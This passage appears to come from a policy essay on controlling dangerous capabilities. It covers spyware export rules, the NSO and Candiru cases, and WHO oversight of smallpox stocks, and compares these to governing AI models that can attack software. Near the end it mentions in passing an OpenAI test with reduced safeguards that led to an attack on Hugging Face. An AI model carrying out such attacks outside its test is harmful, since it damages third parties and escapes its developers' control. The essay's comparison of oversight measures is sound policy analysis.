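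The sellers' exploits also reached people who had never bought them. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of files from the Italian company Hacking Team. The files included an exploit for an unpatched flaw in the Flash browser plug-in, and criminals were using it within days. In 2024 Google reported that hackers linked to the Russian government had used exploits identical or very similar to those of NSO and Intellexa. Google did not know how the hackers had obtained them. The flaws already had patches, so the attacks worked only on phones whose owners had not updated them.

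### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Each member then controls exports of the listed goods under its own laws. In December 2013 the members added tools for "intrusion software", meaning software that someone has "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. It must also do one of two things:

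- extract or change data on the device
- change the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside.

The members controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. In Pegasus's case, this meant the servers and control software that NSO supplied to customers. The members did not control intrusion software itself, because a traveller whose phone carried spyware would then be exporting a controlled item.

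The second item on the list caused the trouble. An exploit almost always defeats a protection and makes a program run instructions supplied from outside, whether a spy or the software maker's own tester wrote it. The spy and the tester differ in intent and in whether the device's owner has agreed, but the code shows neither.

### The 2015 draft rule and the exemptions

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to apply the controls. It would have required a licence to send the listed items to any country except Canada, with a presumption of refusal for tools that contained or supported zero-day exploits. Deliberately violating US export law could bring up to 20 years in prison.

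Security researchers objected that the rule would make their ordinary work a potential crime. Officials replied that describing a flaw would not need a licence, but they acknowledged that explaining how to build an exploit for it could. Researchers often have to explain this to persuade a foreign software maker that a flaw is serious. Google said it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences, some of them to let its engineers in different countries talk to each other. The Commerce Department received more than 260 comments, nearly all critical, and promised to rewrite the rule. HP withdrew that year from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers are paid to reveal flaws so that vendors can fix them, because of the legal complications.

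American negotiators went back to the other members, and in December 2017 they agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure and responses to break-ins from the controls on technology. The members also clarified that the controls did not cover ordinary software updates. In October 2021 the Commerce Department issued a new rule, effective March 2022, that added a broad exception for cybersecurity exports. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission.

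| Activity | US draft rule, 2015 | US rule, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a foreign software maker how to exploit a flaw in its product | Could need a licence | No licence |
| Sharing details of an attack with a foreign team responding to it | Could need a licence | No licence |
| Sending a break-in testing tool to a company in Germany | Licence | Usually no licence |
| Sending the same tool to a Chinese government agency | Licence | Licence |
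| Selling spyware for use on phones without the owners' consent | Licence, which officials would usually refuse if it used zero-days | Licence |

The Commerce Department took more than six years to get from its first draft to a working rule. It succeeded by relying less on what a tool does and more on who receives it and why. This approach is more sensible, but it gives exporters much of the responsibility for judging their customers' intentions.

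The 2013 wording would probably not cover a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can write intrusion software, because its developer did not specially design it for that. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead used its wider export powers against Anthropic's next models. The old limits on encryption had also covered products that people needed for their own defence.

Wassenaar controls would not have stopped NSO even if they had been perfectly worded. Israel is not a member but bases its controls on the Wassenaar list, so NSO needed licences for its sales. Israel granted them, including for customers that later spied on their critics. A licensing system restrains a seller only if the licensing government cares about the victims, and these victims mostly lived in other countries.

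### The American blacklist

On November 3, 2021, the Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru on its Entity List, stating that they had supplied spyware to foreign governments, which used it maliciously against journalists, activists and others. American companies need a licence to sell a listed firm anything covered by export law, and officials apply a "presumption of denial", as Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explains.

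There is good evidence that this hurt NSO. Within weeks the rating agency Moody's warned of a growing risk that the company would default on its debt. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel had cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris dropped talks to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. According to Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, NSO spent at least $7.6 million on American lobbyists between 2020 and 2024 in a campaign to overturn the restrictions. Spending that much suggests the restrictions mattered to the company.

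In late 2025 a group of investors led by the American film producer Robert Simonds bought NSO. Its new chairman, David Friedman, is a former ambassador to Israel and a friend of President Trump. He wants American police forces as customers. NSO was still on the Entity List in June 2026, and as of early December no public report had described its removal. The Treasury, however, has lifted sanctions on three people linked to Predator.

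Candiru's history is less encouraging. It changed its name, and in April 2025 the US firm Integrity Partners bought it in a $30 million deal meant to "bypass US sanctions", according to *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). In October 2026 the Citizen Lab and the advertising security firm Confiant linked the company to spyware that reached phones through online advertisements. Daily Sabah's *Israeli ad firm under fire over harvesting data to deploy spyware* reports that the victims included Al Jazeera staff and that they did not have to click on anything. Five years on the blacklist had apparently not put Candiru out of business.

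### The US government as a customer

In March 2023 President Biden signed an executive order barring federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by a foreign government. A later administration can interpret both tests in a way that permits more spyware.

A $2 million contract that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed with Paragon in 2024 became the test case for the executive order on commercial spyware. Paragon's product Graphite can read encrypted messages on a phone without the user clicking anything. The Biden administration quickly suspended the contract to check whether it complied with the order. The Trump administration revived it in August 2025, although WhatsApp had found earlier that year that someone had targeted about 90 of its users with Graphite. Researchers confirmed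 that the targets included Italian journalists and activists.

In a letter of April 1, 2026, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, acknowledged for the first time that the agency used spyware. He had approved it for operations against fentanyl traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations, and promised that its use would comply with the Constitution. NPR's *ICE acknowledges it is using powerful spyware* (2026) reports that he did not tell lawmakers who could be a target or what legal basis ICE had for using it inside the United States.

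In May the Department of Homeland Security said that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its new owner, and procurement records indicate that the contract closed in January. But the department would not say whether ICE still had Paragon's tools through a third party, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). ICE has admitted using spyware but has not named the product or its supplier. In August Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Greg Casar asked Congress's watchdog agency to investigate federal hacking, as Starks (2026) reports in *Lawmakers seek watchdog review of federal hacking of Americans*.

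The order held up the contract for most of a year under the president who signed it. Under the next president, the same text stopped neither the contract nor ICE's use of spyware. *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Trump also signed a memorandum letting vetted American companies run cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. Private firms that had only supplied tools could now take part in the attacks.

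### WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO

In 2019 NSO's customers used WhatsApp's servers to send Pegasus to about 1,400 people. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, fixed the flaw and sued. A federal court held NSO liable, and in May 2025 a jury awarded about $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut that sum to $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. Reuters' *Meta to take legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* reports that NSO had warned such a ban could put it out of business. NSO has appealed.

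In June 2026 Meta accused NSO of breaking the ban with new test accounts and malicious links, and asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. She refused on October 16. WhatsApp had described 23 suspicious accounts but withheld details of how it had identified them, because it feared this would help spyware companies avoid detection. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Hamilton's view that WhatsApp took "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence. Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason.

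If Meta is right, NSO was sending links that work only if the target clicks, a weaker method than the one it used in 2019. That would be a partial success for the ban, but the court did not find the allegation proven.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree on rules for what they call commercial cyber intrusion capabilities, which include spyware, exploits and hacking for hire. In April 2025 it produced *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025), which 27 countries have now signed. Supporters undertake to consider the risk of repression when they license exports, to have independent bodies review government use of the tools, and to help victims. They should also define a process for deciding what to do with the vulnerabilities they discover, as the United States has done. The code is voluntary, and many of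 its clauses commit governments only to "exploring opportunities".

Britain and France followed with guidelines for spyware companies on November 11, 2026. Under these, sellers should vet their customers, build in safeguards against misuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that companies face no penalty for ignoring the guidelines and that only 14 of the 43 governments at the conference endorsed them. Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware* lists the 14, which include the United States, Italy and Poland. Israel, where NSO is based, did not endorse the guidelines, and neither did Greece or Spain, where governments have faced spyware scandals.

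Human rights groups had asked for a compulsory "kill switch" that would let a seller disable its product after abuse, but they did not get it. In *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026), Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, who supports the process, said that nobody has a clear way to track what governments do to carry out either document.

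The most serious objection to the Pall Mall Process is that it makes spyware respectable. In *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN human rights expert, calls it "an embrace of use". In the same article, Alexandra Paulus, a German security researcher, says in its favor that drafting the code started new debates inside governments. That is a modest achievement, and no one has yet documented a sale that the code prevented.

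### Which measures changed the sellers' behaviour

The measures with visible effects hurt a named company's finances or restricted its access to something it needed. NSO lost lenders and a buyer because of the blacklist, and WhatsApp's lawsuit led to a ban that NSO is still fighting. In 2026 a Greek court also issued what Meta calls the first criminal conviction of spyware executives. Independent researchers and journalists supplied much of the evidence for both that case and the blacklist.

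General export rules had less effect, partly because companies could route sales through other countries. The Israeli vendor Quadream set up a reseller in 2017 to promote its product abroad and get around EU export controls. Bangladesh bought spyware linked to Intellexa through a reseller and a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands. Panagiotopoulos (2026) describes both cases in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*, drawing on research by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

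The market as a whole kept growing. The Atlantic Council counted 435 companies, investors and other participants in 2024 and more than 500 by 2026, though some of the increase may come from better research. The number of countries with the tools also rose. *Curbing the proliferation of commercial spyware starts at the demand-side*, from the Dutch institute Clingendael, argues that control has to start with the governments that buy spyware. This fits the evidence, since sellers can survive losing one customer as long as a hundred governments want their product.

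### The UN norms and the missing treaty

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states, which the General Assembly endorsed. Under these norms, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime or knowingly let others use their territory for attacks. They should also try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and encourage people to report vulnerabilities. Hackers attacked Ukraine's power grid five months after the group reached its agreement, and the United States attributes the attack to Russian military officers. The norms give governments an agreed standard for condemning such an attack but carry no penalty for violations.

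No binding treaty limits cyber weapons. In *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan attribute this to problems of verification, definition and incentives.

Verification would face the same problems as an AI counterpart to the IAEA, because files are easy to hide and inspectors could misuse what they saw. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite. Declaring a stock would also make it useless, because vendors could patch every flaw on the list, whereas missiles still work after an inspector has counted them.

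The dispute over intrusion software shows how hard it is to define a cyber weapon, though this may be the easiest of the three obstacles to overcome. The Chemical Weapons Convention faces a similar difficulty because industry needs many of the chemicals used in weapons. It bans toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes and in quantities suited to those purposes, and it uses inspections to check compliance. A cyber treaty could also define weapons by purpose, but without inspections nobody could verify that purpose.

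Incentives may be the biggest obstacle to a treaty on cyber weapons. The countries with the best cyber forces would give up the most, and they use the same access for spying, which no major power intends to stop. Weaker countries see cyber weapons as a cheap way to hurt stronger ones. *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026) recommends that states work towards binding, enforceable rules for spyware. These might be easier to negotiate than a treaty on military weapons because they would restrict sales by companies and leave governments' own tools alone, though governments would still have to restrict a market they buy from.

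The United States and China were able to agree on a narrower promise in September 2015 because both wanted something. They pledged not to steal companies' trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain, but neither had to declare or give up any exploits. The security company FireEye reported the next year that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply. The decline had begun in mid-2014, after American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers, so the threat of punishment probably did at least as much as the pledge.

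## The two remaining stocks of smallpox virus

Governments agreed to concentrate the smallpox stock for everyone's safety, whereas in most of the earlier cases a holder tried to keep a capability that others wanted. Since the end of 1983, only two laboratories have officially held the virus, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, now Russia.

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026). Up to 30 per cent of those who caught it died. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against the disease in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Countries then stopped routine vaccination, so most people alive today have no protection against the virus.

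### How the virus ended up in two places

On August 24, 1978, Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, went into hospital with a fever. Doctors later diagnosed smallpox, and she died on September 11. A minister confirmed that scientists were working with the virus in the same building (UK Parliament, 1978). Her darkroom was above their laboratory, according to WHYY's *The tragic case of smallpox's final victim*. Parker's mother caught the disease but survived. The official inquiry, Shooter's *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (1980), suspected that the virus had travelled through an air duct, though other experts have disputed this.

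Parker had not worked with the virus, and she fell ill ten months after the last natural case. *Evaluation of smallpox vaccination policy* (Arita and Breman, 1979) warned that the stocks in at least 12 laboratories posed a "real danger" to eradication. WHO wanted no more than four laboratories to keep the virus by 1980.

The other holders destroyed their samples or sent them to one of the remaining centres. Japan sent its collection to the American centre while it built a new laboratory. The transfer was supposedly temporary, but the campaign group Third World Network found no sign that the samples went back. By the end of 1983 the virus was officially held only at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at an institute in Moscow. Russia moved its collection in 1994 to VECTOR, a research centre in Siberia. The United States and the Soviet Union had both supported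 the eradication campaign, and during the Cold War probably neither would have accepted the other as the only holder.

Most laboratories had little reason to refuse, because nobody needed to treat the disease any more and manufacturers made the vaccine from vaccinia, a milder related virus.

### How WHO inspects the laboratories and approves research

In 2007 the World Health Assembly, where every WHO member state has a vote, told WHO to inspect both sites every two years. Independent experts usually inspect a laboratory after it has shut down and been decontaminated for annual maintenance, so they can enter areas that are hard to visit while staff are handling live virus. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) lists 16 areas of laboratory management that they check. They grade any problems they find by urgency, and WHO publishes their reports after removing sensitive security details. After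 its 2017 visit to Atlanta, WHO asked the CDC for an action plan within 30 days.

WHO also controls what scientists may do with the virus. The two laboratories submit proposals to an advisory committee with members from every region of the world, and WHO's staff give the final approval. In 2018 the staff approved ten continuing projects. Scientists may handle live virus only in the high-security rooms of the two sites, and WHO prohibits them from genetically engineering it.

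These controls depend on the holders' cooperation, because WHO can't force its way into a laboratory or destroy a vial. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* (variola is the virus's scientific name) shows that inspectors visited VECTOR in early 2019 and did not return until October 2023, four years and eight months later. The pandemic probably explains part of the delay. In September 2019, a gas cylinder exploded in a VECTOR building and started a fire, according to Protothema's *Gas explosion rips through Russian laboratory containing smallpox, Ebola & HIV viruses* (2019). No outbreak followed, but WHO did not inspect the site for another four years.

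### The repeated decisions to postpone destruction

WHO meant the two stocks to be temporary, but it has put off their destruction for more than 30 years:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1993 | The first planned date for destruction passes |
| 1996 | The Assembly decides to destroy the virus in June 1999 |
| 1999 | The Assembly lets the laboratories keep it until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | The Assembly extends the "temporary" arrangement without a fixed end |
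| 2011 | The Assembly reaffirms that the virus should be destroyed but postpones discussion of a date for three years |
| 2014, 2016 and 2019 | The Assembly discusses the matter again and sets no date |
| 2024 | The Assembly endorses keeping the virus, with a review by 2029 |

The 2011 debate was the most openly political. The United States and Russia wanted another five years, Iran led the opposition, and the Assembly settled on three years, according to *WHO punts on smallpox* in The Scientist and a report by MyJoyOnline.

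Supporters of keeping the virus say that scientists need it to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and drugs. In 2018 most members of WHO's advisory committee thought vaccine developers no longer needed live virus beyond the studies already approved. The committee was divided over diagnostic tests. Most members thought drug developers still needed live virus, because there are no smallpox patients on whom to test a drug. Developers instead test drugs on animals infected with related viruses and, in the laboratory, on smallpox virus itself.

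American regulators had approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, that July. The committee wanted a second drug that worked differently, in case the virus became resistant to the first. This worry was reasonable, since by the end of 2024 doctors had seen resistance in a few people who needed long treatment for mpox, a related disease, according to WHO's *Progress reports*. But in 2021 American regulators approved brincidofovir, which does work differently, although they warn against taking it for long. Its approval weakens the committee's 2018 argument.

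The committee now cites mpox as one reason to keep the virus. From January 2022 to July 2026, countries reported 190,683 confirmed mpox cases and 529 deaths, according to WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026). Doctors have used smallpox vaccines and drugs against mpox, and in 2024 member states accepted that smallpox research had helped.

Supporters of destruction reply that researchers already have the virus's complete genetic sequence and can make vaccines without the virus. Asher cites a 2010 WHO-commissioned review that concluded the stocks served no essential public health purpose. The People's Health Movement, an international network of health activists, points out in *Smallpox eradication* that inspectors keep finding things to improve at both laboratories. Some scientists, however, object to deliberately destroying a species and its genetic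 information. Joklik made the scientific case for keeping the virus in *The Remaining Smallpox Virus Stocks Are Too Valuable To Be Destroyed*.

Opponents of destruction have a practical advantage because the virus stays where it is if the Assembly fails to agree. The two countries that hold it have usually wanted to keep it.

### The arrangement in 2026

The United States left WHO on January 22, 2026, so one of the two holders no longer belongs to the organisation that oversees the stocks. In March, 20 US senators asked the government whether it still accepted WHO's authority over inspections (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). They also asked how the CDC would check that Russia was complying, since CDC staff had taken part in past inspections of the Russian site.

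The CDC admitted WHO's inspectors from April 27 to May 1, and they found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026). WHO had inspected VECTOR the previous November. Both holders still accept outside inspection, even though the United States has left WHO and its relations with Russia are poor. But the United States no longer has a vote in the World Health Assembly, and a future administration could turn the inspectors away without breaking a membership obligation.

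### The Soviet weapons programme

The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide eradication campaign in 1958 and gave large amounts of vaccine to it. It was also turning the virus into a weapon. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in a memoir that the weapon was made from a strain a Soviet medical team had brought back from India, and that the army kept about 20 tonnes of it near Moscow. In December 1990 scientists tested a new version in an explosion chamber at VECTOR. By then the Soviet Union had been one of the two official holders of the virus for seven years. It had also joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which did not provide for inspectors.

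These quantities and dates are uncertain because Alibek is the main public source for them. But Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. A former Soviet general, Pyotr Burgasov, blamed a weapons test for a 1971 outbreak in the Kazakh port of Aralsk, where ten people caught smallpox and three died.

The Soviet Union had this weapon before 1983, so the weapon did not result from concentrating the stock. But WHO's approval made smallpox research there look legitimate, and even a perfect inspection of the official collection would have missed the army's supply. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem with undeclared material in Iraq. If Alibek is right, other countries did not become safe from Soviet smallpox by giving up their samples, but they were safer from accidents in a dozen other laboratories and still had a vaccine.

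### The forgotten vials of 2014

In 2014, staff clearing out a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health in Maryland found 16 vials that were labeled as smallpox or looked suspicious. The CDC found the virus's DNA in six of them, and all six still contained live virus after about 60 years. One strain was previously unknown. The CDC sequenced the samples and destroyed them in front of WHO staff and other witnesses.

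These vials had been forgotten rather than hidden. American officials mistakenly thought all the country's virus was in Atlanta, even though the United States was one of the two countries the world trusted most to keep track of it. Other forgotten samples may exist in countries with worse records. Supporters of keeping the official stocks cite this possibility, since an unexpected outbreak might require new research. It is equally a reason to keep vaccine, which helps wherever the virus comes from.

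### Rebuilding a virus from published information

Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that does not cause serious disease in people and has probably died out in nature. A Canadian team rebuilt it from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier, told WHO's committee in 2016 and published the work in January 2018. The project reportedly cost about $100,000. Smallpox has a similar genome, which scientists had published in the 1990s, so the experiment made it much more plausible that someone could recreate smallpox without a sample from Atlanta or VECTOR.

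In 2015, a group of experts advising WHO concluded that the risk of smallpox returning had increased. WHO's recommendations now prohibit any attempt to make live smallpox virus from DNA, and prohibit every laboratory except the two repositories from holding more than 20 per cent of the genome. But governments have to write these recommendations into their own laws, and a secret weapons programme would ignore them.

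Skill and equipment are still obstacles. Specialists made the horsepox virus, and *Can an ancient virus be brought back to life?*, an article published by Gavi (2026), the vaccine alliance, explains that recreating smallpox from old DNA would take deliberate laboratory work. No one has publicly reported rebuilding smallpox in the eight years since the horsepox paper. Still, the experiment weakened the arguments both for and against destroying the two collections. Destroying them would prevent an accident or theft there but would no longer put the virus out of reach, and researchers who needed live virus in an emergency could probably make it again.

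### Does the smallpox comparison fit AI cyber weapons?

Other people can rebuild both the smallpox virus and AI models that can attack software, but they have much less reason to rebuild the virus. It has almost no commercial value, and anyone who made it would risk infecting their own country. Rival AI companies soon build models that can attack software because the ability comes with general improvements that customers want. Laboratories gave up smallpox willingly because they had little use for it, whereas an AI company that gave up its best model would lose its business.

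The smallpox virus sits in a known number of vials in two buildings, but counting them would not reveal every theft, because a thief could take a trace of the virus and grow more. The inspections therefore guard mainly against accidents and neglect. Inspectors at an AI company would have the same difficulty detecting copied files. They could usefully check who has access to the weights, how the company isolates its tests and whether it has fixed the problems from the last visit. WHO publishes its findings on such matters, while the US government has stopped publishing its reviews of AI models.

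WHO's approval of each research project could also be a model for AI, with an outside committee approving tests that run with reduced safeguards. OpenAI did not need outside permission for the July test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Companies run far more tests than the ten smallpox projects of 2018, so the committee would have to limit itself to tests of the strongest models.

Countries without the virus can still defend themselves against smallpox. In 2019 the world had an estimated 600 to 700 million doses of vaccine, enough for fewer than one person in ten. That could still be enough, because people with smallpox become infectious only once they develop a fever, a week or more after catching the virus. Health workers can trace and vaccinate the people each patient has met, and a dose given within a few days of exposure often prevents the disease. WHO had only 2.8 million doses,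 and four countries had promised another 27 million, so poorer countries would depend on donations from others.

A software patch is better than a vaccine in some ways, because it costs almost nothing to copy and removes the flaw for good, while each new generation of people would need vaccinating again. But the same vaccine works against all known strains of smallpox, including any that someone rebuilds, whereas a patch usually closes a single flaw. Governments can store vaccine years before an outbreak, but nobody can store patches for flaws that an AI model has not yet found. Offline backups and manual controls come closer to a vaccine, because they help a hospital or power company recover no matter which flaw the attacker used.
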